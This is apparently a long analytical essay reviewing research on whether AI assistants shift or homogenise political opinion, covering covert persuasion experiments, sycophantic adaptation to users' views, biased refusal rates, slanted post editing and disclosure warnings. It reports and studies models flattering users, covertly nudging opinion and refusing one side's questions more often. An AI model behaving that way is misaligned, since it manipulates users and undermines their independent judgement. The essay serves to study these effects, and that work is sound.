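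A 1-point effect would be hard to confirm. Given the uncertainty in this experiment, a similar one would need roughly 37,000 people, instead of 2,566, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer might therefore tip a close vote, on purpose or by accident, without anyone being able to prove it from the result.

Outsiders could instead look for the cause by regularly asking assistants the same political questions and checking whether the answers change. Users may notice too. People with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although their actual use didn't fall measurably. Users noticed the openly persuasive AI far more. A company that wants a large effect would probably need its assistant to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the company easier to catch.

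These results weaken the version of the scale argument in which occasional political remarks from an assistant would transform public opinion. They support a narrower version, in which the main risk is long, fact-filled arguments with people who have chosen to talk about politics. The covert experiment tested brief, unrequested remarks, so it doesn't show that such arguments would be harmless. Velez and colleagues also relied on instructions alone, and the British study found that extra training can make a model more persuasive.

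None of the experiments tested the behaviour that developers forbid by default, which is giving a fair account of both sides and then adding an opinion. A user who asks for that opinion has chosen the subject and is attentive, as in the paid conversations, but the opinion might be a single sentence, as brief as the remarks about basic income. Its effect probably lies between the two results, and would depend heavily on whether the assistant went on to defend the opinion.

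## Do shared assistants make people's opinions more alike?

Few researchers have tested whether shared assistants make people's opinions more alike. Such a test must measure the spread of opinions, not just the average, before and after people use an assistant.

### Ten minutes with a discussion partner

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the most direct test. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals before and after a chat with one of six leading models. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics, from taxes and voting rules to how humanlike chatbots should be, and each participant discussed one topic. The researchers left the models close to their default settings, did not tell them to persuade, and encouraged participants to treat them as discussion partners. About a quarter of participants, the control group, chatted about travel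 instead.

The proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question competing experts and then give their views again. Hewitt and colleagues use these polls as a standard for healthy influence, because people with opposing politics can accept the procedure without agreeing on what conclusions it should produce.

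The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said their views had changed. Proposals that gained support after deliberation in the polls also tended to gain it after a chat with an AI. The control group showed no such pattern, so the effect seems to come from discussing the subject and not just from using a chatbot.

But people's views became more varied in the conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the general political questions and by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots, whereas in the polls it had fallen by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations.

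The increase in spread is only about 1% of the scale's length, and it may not be real. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Answering the same questions twice might also explain part of the increase. The study therefore provides no evidence that assistants make opinions more alike, and only weak evidence that they make them more varied.

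Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be a reason for the contrast with the polls. A Republican in a deliberative poll has to talk with Democrats who disagree, while an assistant may respond favorably to whatever the user says. The researchers did not test this explanation.

They also found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on people's views, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This fits the worry that switching brands does little to vary the advice. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

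The models date from 2025, and the researchers measured views immediately after a single conversation. More importantly, the models were not promoting a position. An assistant that gave everyone the same opinion on a wealth tax might narrow the spread of views more than these models did.

### The case for convergence

Some writers, including the philosopher Dan Williams, author of *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), expect assistants to bring people's beliefs closer together over time. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with the word "technocratising" for this effect. In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are moving it back. He argues that AI companies hope to profit hugely from selling expert-level intelligence,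 so partisan or false answers make their product worse and expose them to legal and reputational risks. He also thinks people accept an expert's opinion more easily from a polite machine than from an expert who seems to look down on them.

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, makes a similar argument by distinguishing media that make a population's views of reality diverge from media that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge, because it spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions. He expects language models to make them converge. His main example is a dispute on X about an immigration agent who shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and it answered that she had not, which annoyed many of the conservatives involved. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave Matthews similar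 answers. He argues that the models agree because their developers train them on much the same text, and that they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context.

#### The television precedent

Matthews compares this with American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, and the figure was still 75% a decade later. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources.

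Matthews thinks this gave Americans a shared sense of reality, but with a limited and slanted view of what was respectable. In 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who challenged racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, he could have said the same things without trouble.

The viewing figures show that Americans watched the same news, but not that it made their opinions more alike. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, points out that the gap between Democrats and Republicans began to grow in the 1970s and attributes this to political causes. The three networks still dominated the evening news then, so a shared source of news was evidently not enough to stop the parties from moving apart.

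#### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tried to measure whether chatbots moderate opinion. According to the news site Hvylya, he had each chatbot talk with simulated users about 61 topics from a large survey of American voters. Half of the users had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the other half had no political background.

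Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. In the extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he reports that Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. The moderating effect remained when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

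However, this study used language models to simulate its users, so it did not measure changes in real people's opinions. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by giving 80% weight to the starting view and 20% to the chatbot's reply. A user who starts at 100 on a 100-point scale and gets a reply of 60 must therefore end at 92. The study observed the chatbot's reply, but the 8-point shift comes from the chosen weight. Rosen-Birch adds that the persuasion study cited to justify the weight tested models that were told to persuade, and does not support a general shift of 20%.

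He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. This seems unfair, because half the simulated users had political personas and Burn-Murdoch reports the results for chatbots that knew the users' leanings. The analysis is reasonable evidence that chatbots give hardliners replies more moderate than their own views, but it can't show whether real hardliners would listen.

Even if they did, Grok and its rivals would pull people towards different positions. A conservative who used Grok and a liberal who used ChatGPT might both become more moderate and still be on opposite sides.

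#### Consensus or control?

From Arse to Elbow objects to both the hope behind this research and the data. The blog argues that centrists like AI because it keeps political debate within strict bounds, and that this will probably marginalise unorthodox views on the left as well as the right. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, its author also concluded that the "far left" position in the source data was essentially Barack Obama's. If that is right, some of the movement away from the extremes was away from the views of a mainstream president.

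Roper has a related objection about ownership. Newspapers and television networks had powerful owners too, but he thinks AI companies have even less interest in challenging the powerful than a typical media business does.

More uniform opinion is a gain when it comes from agreeing on the evidence. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never endorsed claims that vaccines cause autism or that elections were rigged, and a public that dropped those beliefs would be more uniform and better informed. Some of today's fringe opinions will turn out to be right, as From Arse to Elbow says, so an assistant should explain the evidence and its gaps. But the chance that a fringe opinion is right doesn't justify giving every claim equal credit.

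This reply works less well when a consensus mixes facts with values, as economists' views on tariffs may. An assistant that passed on such views as expert opinion would spread the economists' priorities along with their knowledge. The critics therefore have a stronger case on subjects such as tariffs and immigration than on vaccines.

### Similar writing and similar thinking

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) give the broadest argument that AI makes people more alike. Their article, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, reviews other people's research on diversity in how people write, what perspective they take and how they reason.

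There is fairly strong evidence that AI assistants make people's writing more alike. When people use a model to polish Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays, the texts become more similar in complexity, and the writer's personality, age or political affiliation becomes harder to predict from them. In experiments on creative work, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more alike.

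Much of the evidence on perspective comes from testing models, not the people who use them. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions from international surveys of values a thousand times, and its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of rich Western countries. Some of the evidence on reasoning has the same limitation. In one task, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn the right labels for a set of vehicles when it reasoned step by step, because it stuck to a general rule and overlooked the exceptions. This may be a weakness in the model, but it doesn't show that its users start to think the same way.

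Polished writing can also hide differences of opinion without reducing them. A socialist and a conservative who both use ChatGPT to tidy up a letter to their council may sound alike and still want opposite things. Sourati and colleagues do cite an experiment that measured opinions. People who wrote about social media with the help of a model that favoured one side tended to adopt its stance in their text, and a later survey found that their own views had shifted. Because the models were deliberately biased, the experiment is better evidence of the effect a shared bias could have than of the effect ordinary assistants are having.

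Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity can make it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. They also point out that nobody has yet followed people long enough to learn how years of relying on these models would change their thinking.

### Assistants that adapt to their users

The argument for convergence depends on an assistant saying much the same thing to everyone. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed their views on a topic over several friendly messages. In the abortion conversations, for example, their views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each of these users then asked the same question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models graded the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to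 10 (legal in all cases).

The table shows how often each system avoided taking a position on abortion, and how its average answer varied between types of user when it did take one.

| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
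| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

Timoneda calls every answer without a position a refusal. Many of these answers set out both sides, so they are closer to political reticence.

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. DeepSeek rarely took a position, but when it did, it told strong conservatives that abortion should be almost totally banned and gave most other users a liberal answer. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and Claude are based on fewer than 200 answers each, so they are less certain than those for GPT-5.5.

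Some systems sided with the user before being asked directly for a position. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda graded the replies to users' earlier remarks about abortion. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these remarks averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, yet DeepSeek declined to take a position on most of the direct questions that followed. A user would probably remember the earlier agreement at least as well as the later neutrality.

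The systems adapted much less on settled questions. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost identical answers to strong sceptics and to people who accepted the science. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of Grok's answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

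The assistants adapted most on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a trivial question where every system moved towards the user's taste. They can therefore agree with users, even though they held back on abortion. Timoneda attributes that restraint to developers' choices, although an outsider can't tell how much of the behaviour any company intended.

These results make strong homogenisation less likely on contested issues, but they don't prove that assistants drive people apart. GPT-5.5's average answers to strong conservatives and strong liberals were 3.6 points apart, and the views of such users probably differ by more. If people moved part of the way towards whatever the assistant told them, GPT-5.5 would still bring the two groups closer, though more slowly than an assistant that gave everyone the same opinion. But people who hear new arguments for their own side may become more extreme,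 which would fit the slight increase in spread that Hewitt and colleagues found. Timoneda's audit used scripts instead of real users, so it can't show how people would respond.

### When AI edits what people say to each other

An assistant can affect opinion by rewriting the messages that people send each other, even if it never talks to anyone about politics. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. The models still shifted posts in consistent directions, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same directions.

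Models' stated opinions only moderately predicted how they edited people's posts. On atheism, models expressed positive opinions but made posts less favourable to it. A developer that checked only its assistant's stated opinions would miss this.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what such edits could do in a social network, using an extended version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which people stay partly attached to their original opinions. People read edited posts, shift a little and write new posts, which the AI edits again. In the simplest case, where the AI edits every post, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run effect is:

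long-run shift = one-off shift × (1−λ) / [λ + (1−λ)(1−k)]

Here λ is the weight people give their original opinion, and k is the share of a writer's opinion that remains after the AI edits the post, with the AI's neutral point replacing the rest. If λ is 0.3, k is 0.9 and one round of editing moves the average post by 2 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion would eventually move by about 3.8 points. With λ at 0.1 instead, it would move by about 9.5 points.

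In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. If the bias is very small, the shift can still be small even at that multiple. The simulated users who adopted the AI accepted every edit, whereas real people can reject a version that doesn't sound like them. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure anyone's opinion, and they recommend a large study of real users to check the model.

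The study is also mainly about opinions shifting in one direction. In the simplest version of the model, if everyone listened equally to everyone else, the editing would move the average opinion without changing the spread, because each person would receive the same extra push. In a network divided into like-minded groups, the editing could also bring those groups closer together.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. They ran its published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations backed the post's position 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one instruction, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed it, they found no statistically significant bias. A single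 sentence from the company was enough to push the explanations to one side, which is a difficulty for Williams and Matthews, who expect the models' shared training to pull them towards expert opinion.

### Which outcome is more likely?

Whether shared assistants make people's opinions more alike probably depends on the kind of question. Convergence is more likely on well-established facts, because most assistants give nearly everyone the same answer and keep to it when users push back. The consistency of those answers is well supported, but I would be more confident that users' beliefs converge if researchers had tracked them over months.

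On contested questions of value, the evidence leans slightly against the idea that shared assistants make opinions more alike. Hewitt and colleagues measured real people's opinions and found no narrowing, and Timoneda's audit offers a plausible reason. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reported that advice made people's choices more alike even when the AI flattered them. Neither convergence nor fragmentation is well established. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, partly because most people will continue to pay little attention to political news. That would be consistent with the eight-week experiment on basic income, in which views moved little.

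There is better evidence that different assistants push opinions in the same direction. Six models moved Americans' views in similar ways, and models from several companies edited posts in the same direction. The argument from scale therefore has more support as a warning about a shift in one direction than about uniformity.

Assistants that gave political opinions also wouldn't automatically give everyone the same ones. GPT-5.5 took positions on abortion far more often than the other systems, and it gave liberals and conservatives different answers. To make people's opinions on abortion more alike, a developer would first have to make its assistant give both groups the same answer.

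## Does withholding an opinion remove the influence?

A reticent assistant still has to respond when millions of people ask it about abortion or taxes. If they all get much the same summary, any slant in it reaches as many people as an opinion would. Critics can therefore use the scale rationale against reticence, because if repetition makes an opinion dangerous, it should make a refusal or a balanced summary dangerous too. Doctors' advice about guns differs with their own party even when they never mention politics, and an assistant's political lean could affect its answers in the same way.

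### Refusing to discuss a subject

OpenAI accepts this objection about refusals. The October 2025 Model Spec says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. OpenAI faults both an assistant that calls the subject outside its scope and one that describes the square's monuments and cultural importance but leaves out the massacre. The second answer may do more harm, because a user who had never heard of the massacre would not notice that anything was missing.

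The claim about the status quo is a little too strong. Silence about Tiananmen helps the Chinese government because the government censors other sources. But an assistant that refused to discuss legalising cannabis would leave users with whatever they heard elsewhere, which might well favour a change in the law.

OpenAI also argues from scale, and its clearest such argument about political discussion is against silence. Since February 2025, the Model Spec has warned the assistant against avoiding subjects where doing so, "repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". OpenAI never explicitly uses scale to justify withholding opinions. When it announced that February version, it added that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

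Refusals can also favour one side. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models with questions on 45 topics about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected candidates for president. Asked about the harms of a candidate's policies, the models refused 35.6% of the time for Biden and 16.9% for Trump. Asked about the benefits, they refused 15.8% of the time for Biden and 21.0% for Trump. A user who received one of these refusals would probably have attributed it to general caution about politics.

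Those models are now old, and OpenAI later tested its own models and found few unjustified refusals. Since the main developers already want their assistants to discuss politics, the objection matters more if it also applies to balanced answers.

### What a balanced answer still decides

An assistant that explains a dispute without taking a side can still influence the user in several ways.

- **Selection.** A short answer has room for only a few arguments, and the user may never hear the others.
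- **Order.** Whichever side comes first may shape how the user reads the other.
- **Wording.** "Inheritance tax" and "death tax" can describe the same policy, but they don't sound equally fair.
- **Open and closed questions.** The assistant has to decide which questions deserve two sides at all.

An assistant that withholds its opinions still has to choose which facts to present and which moral questions to treat as closed. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz points out that everyone wants an assistant to select facts to some extent, since users care about some facts more than others. He also argues that whoever decides which moral questions are closed gains a lot of power, because people can then win a dispute by getting their position classed as a fundamental right.

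One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily a question can seem settled. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer begins "Absolutely!" OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it brings up the nation's unfinished work for marginalised communities. Most Americans would probably agree with OpenAI, especially as the user seems to want reassurance. But someone who thinks the holiday hides a history of slavery and conquest would say that the approved answer favours one side.

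#### Two answers about tax

Suppose two assistants get the question "Should taxes on the wealthy go up?" One replies:

> Supporters say that higher taxes on the wealthy would pay for schools and hospitals, and that people who gain most from society owe it most. Opponents say that some wealthy people would move abroad to avoid paying, and that tax offices would need more staff to check complicated returns.

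The other replies:

> Opponents say that higher taxes on the wealthy would discourage investment that creates jobs, and that people have a right to keep what they earn. Supporters say that the extra money would reduce government borrowing, and that polls usually show that most voters favour taxing the wealthy more.

Neither assistant gives an opinion. Both give each side two arguments and almost the same number of words, and attribute every claim to the people who make it. But the first assistant gives supporters a concrete benefit and a moral principle, while opponents get two practical problems that a determined government might solve. The second assistant does the reverse. A user who already knew the debate would notice the missing arguments, but one trying to learn about it would not.

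OpenAI's sample answer to a very similar question has a milder version of this problem. It puts the case for higher taxes first and says some supporters think the taxes promote fairness. It gives opponents several economic arguments about investment, growth and tax havens, but doesn't mention the argument that the taxes would be unfair. It is a sensible short answer, and one economist who gave it would do no harm. But if ChatGPT gave it to a million people, all of them would get an answer missing the same argument, whereas a million human advisers would leave out different things.

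An assistant may also influence political views through moral language. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that a deontological model, which judges actions by duties and rules, made users more inclined to think that way. Those users in turn responded more negatively to all the social and political policies in the study. A utilitarian model, which judges actions by their results, also changed users' moral views, but this had no clear effect on their views of the policies. The researchers inferred the link between moral and policy views from a statistical model, so it is less certain than the effect on moral views. If the link is real, an assistant could influence people's politics while helping them with a family dilemma.

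### Voters who talked to models with no orders to persuade

Potter and colleagues also tested whether talking with a model affected how people planned to vote. They had 695 registered American voters exchange five rounds of messages about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told the models to discuss the policies and did not ask them to persuade anyone. A control group of 240 people wrote their thoughts on political questions without using AI. Everyone in the AI group divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation.

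Biden's average score in that group rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the conversations raised it by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. These changes give a better idea of how far people moved than the figure Potter and colleagues emphasise, which is the growth in Biden's lead among these voters from 0.7% to 4.6%. They counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new vote.

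GPT-4, which had the weakest lean towards Biden, persuaded Trump supporters more than Llama 3, which had the strongest. GPT-4 raised their average score for Biden from 8.2 to 11.5, while Llama 3 raised it from 6.8 to 7.6. Some Trump supporters disliked the models' obvious slant and became more favourable to Trump. One participant praised a model for making valid points against Biden and said it "wasn't biased". Undecided voters, by contrast, moved further when the model's replies favoured Biden more strongly.

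There is only weak evidence that a hidden slant works best on people with opposing views. Among Trump supporters, the link between the strength of the slant and the change in their views was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that models can move voters without being told to. It doesn't show how a reticent assistant would affect them, because these models often supported Biden openly. The researchers also could not tell whether people responded to the slant, to accurate information or to something else about the conversation.

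### One-sided summaries on a balanced page

A later experiment separates selection from other kinds of influence more clearly. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some participants saw only these results, while others also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

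The summaries contained only information from the results on the same page. Yet summaries of the benefits made people's attitudes about 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries of the harms made them about 0.40 points less favourable. This left people who read opposite summaries almost 0.8 points apart, although they had all seen the same twelve results. The harm summaries also changed people's support for policies and what they intended to do by about a third of a point. The benefit summaries had no clear effect on either.

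The summary's position mattered less. Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by another 0.26 points, but the effect for benefit summaries was smaller and could have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues found no clear effect of position on intentions or policy support.

These results are good evidence that selection alone can influence people, and that having the other side's arguments nearby doesn't fully prevent it. But the researchers told the model to be one-sided, and a reticent assistant isn't supposed to be. The slant in the two tax answers is much subtler, so its effect would probably be smaller. The topics were also health disputes, which few people vote on, and participants gave their views right after looking at a page they couldn't click on. The benefit summaries more easily swayed people who knew less about a topic, so the effects might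 be weaker on familiar party disputes.

### A neutral assistant among simulated people

Even an assistant with no slant could change opinion by drawing people towards the middle. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) looked for this effect in a simulation of 50,000 group discussions. Language models played the people, each with a background that included details such as education and politics. They rated their agreement with one of 50 controversial statements on a five-point scale, heard other views and rated it again, for seven rounds. In some discussions they also consulted an AI assistant, which the researchers had told to be neutral, to agree with the user or to disagree.

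The researchers then compared each group's final average rating with the rating it reached without an assistant. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant changed the average by 0.069 points and a disagreeing one by 0.123. In groups of like-minded people, the neutral assistant changed it by 0.123 points, almost as much as the 0.128 for a disagreeing assistant. (The assistant had the largest effect when it disagreed and also knew the user's background, at 0.211 points in mixed groups.)

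Grisold and Schneider think the neutral assistant kept similar people from pushing each other towards extremes. That is plausible, but their measure can't confirm it because it records how far the average moved and not the direction. A group that became more extreme would get the same score as one that became more moderate by the same amount. Two runs of the same discussion would also differ a little by chance, so the score would be above zero even if the assistant had no effect.

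A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and it lets researchers compare many situations that would be too expensive to test on people. It can also reveal possibilities nobody had considered, such as neutrality mattering more in a group that already agrees. But it can't show that real groups behave this way. Models playing people may change their positions more easily than a stubborn person would, and Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that models tend to flatten the differences between social groups. They offer their findings as hypotheses to test in experiments with people.

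The simulated assistant also differed from a reticent one because it answered the question under discussion. When told to be neutral, it was therefore closer to a committed centrist. A reticent assistant explains both sides without recommending the midpoint, so users may have less reason to move there.

Grisold and Schneider suggest that regulators could require companies to tell their models to be neutral, to counter extremist views, but they accept that this could reduce the diversity of opinion. In the simple model of influence, even an adviser at the exact centre causes this homogenisation.

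### Does reticence still reduce the total?

Defenders of reticence can reply that withholding an opinion doesn't have to remove all of an assistant's influence to be worthwhile. The information an assistant selects, and how it orders and words that information, affect users whether or not it also gives an opinion. If the opinion adds to that influence, withholding it reduces the total.

How much withholding opinions reduces an assistant's influence depends on how often people ask for them. Suppose the slant in an assistant's answers moves users by 0.5 points in each political conversation, and a stated opinion would move them 2 points further in the same direction. If users ask for an opinion in one political conversation in twenty, opinions add an average of 0.1 points per conversation. Withholding them would then cut the total by only a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.5. If the developer had already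 reduced the slant to 0.1 points, withholding opinions would halve the total. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule against opinions can matter less than the slant in the answers that everyone gets.

Stating an opinion could weaken the influence of a slant elsewhere in the answer by making users more suspicious. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is biased. If so, an assistant that withholds its opinion but has a hidden slant could influence some users more than one that states its opinion openly.

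An assistant can influence users without stating an opinion, and that influence isn't always bad. In their study of policy discussions, Hewitt and colleagues gave the models only one instruction, not to reveal their name or maker, and people's views still moved in much the same direction as in deliberative polls. If users change their minds because they have learned something, a developer has no reason to prevent it. The objection is strongest when users change their minds because of what the assistant left out.

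Developers can reduce some of this influence while still having the assistant withhold its opinions. An assistant could choose at random which side of a dispute to present first, so any effect of order would largely cancel out across its users. The choice of arguments is harder to fix, because somebody has to judge which ones are strongest. A developer could ask committed supporters of each side whether an answer includes the arguments they care about most, which would probably catch the problem in both tax answers above.

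On present evidence, the reply works fairly well against directional shift. Nobody has shown that a careful, balanced answer moves people as far as a one-sided argument does, and Xu and colleagues got their effects from summaries that omitted one side entirely. The reply is weaker against homogenisation, because a neutral assistant could still make people's views more alike, although Hewitt and colleagues found no sign of this in real conversations.

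A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could give one group a balanced answer, a second group the same answer with a sentence of opinion at the end, and a third group an equally long answer with different arguments, then measure how far each group's views moved. If the second group moved much further than the first, the case for withholding opinions would be stronger. If the third group moved as far as the second, developers would have good reason to worry at least as much about which arguments their assistants choose as about whether they state an opinion.

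## Would open disclosure or a choice of viewpoints work better?

An assistant that keeps its opinions private can still influence users through the arguments it selects, so disclosure or a choice of viewpoints might work better. The assistant could state its political lean so that users can allow for it, or let each user set its viewpoint. Rival companies could also sell assistants with different declared politics, much as newspapers openly take different political positions.

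An alternative is better than withholding opinions by default only if it treats individual users at least as well as a discreet professional would, and does no more than withholding does to shift public opinion or make it more uniform.

### Telling users about a lean

Journell defended teachers who disclose their politics on the grounds that students can allow for a bias they know about. Experiments with persuasive chatbots suggest that adults do this to some extent, but only if the disclosure includes some information about the chatbot's aims.

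Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes almost no difference to how much it persuades them. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose this since 2 August 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew that it was an AI.

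A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would take and an order to hide its purpose. The chatbot moved them by only 6.3 points. They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties for it. A milder notice about an assistant's political lean might have less effect, because an order to hide a purpose sounds sinister.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a much vaguer warning can work about as well. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short notice before talking with an AI that usually argued against their view. The notice said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. It reduced the change in participants' views by about 48%. It had no significant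 effect on their trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this had no clear additional effect. The general warning reduced the AI's influence by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between them. If the two warnings work about equally well, an assistant may not need to declare its politics to give users most of the benefit.

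#### Why a warning can spoil good advice

In both of those studies, the AI argued about contested policies, but a warning looks less attractive when the AI is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (February 2026), Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds, under instructions to be persuasive but not to invent evidence.

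Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest message also cited donations or remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that suggested sympathy for that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who read no message, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who read the strongest one. In the group without a message, 34% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest message.

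The warning had this effect because it gave people a reason to distrust the assistant without identifying which claims to distrust. A user who knows that an assistant leans left can't tell whether its figures on rent control are wrong. Transcripts of the conversations show that people who read the strongest message wrote and argued more rather than losing interest, which suggests that they were defending their side against an opponent.

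Suppose an assistant's answers move a user 4 points towards what the evidence supports and 1 point towards the assistant's own lean. A warning that halved both effects would remove half a point of bias, but also 2 points of movement towards the evidence. If the lean were strong and the evidence poor, the same warning would do more good than harm. Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on helpful persuasion, so nobody knows whether it would weaken that as well.

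DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried a notice saying that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, without saying in which direction. It had no detectable effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning halved persuasion. The wording may explain the difference, since the first notice described a flaw that developers try to fix, while the second raised the possibility of manipulation. The topics also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

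Their design also shows a weakness in disclosure. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. DiGiuseppe and Robison say they used only factual information, yet they gave the same model opposite labels by choosing different facts. A company writing its own disclosure could be just as selective.

#### When the assistant agrees with the user

Warnings seem to work worst when an assistant tells people what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but left them about as sure they were right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim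 and colleagues cite a similar result for political discussions. This is a problem for disclosure because some assistants adapt their political answers to the user, and users may see no reason to correct for a lean they share.

#### A declared party

Stating a lean also gives people expectations about what the assistant will say. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot breaks those expectations. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that represented one of the two parties. Chatbots for either party could agree or disagree with the participant.

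When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with people, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one was 5.3 points smaller than when their own party's chatbot agreed with them. When their own party's chatbot disagreed, the gap was 3.1 points smaller. People's views on the issue didn't change, and most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least a month later.

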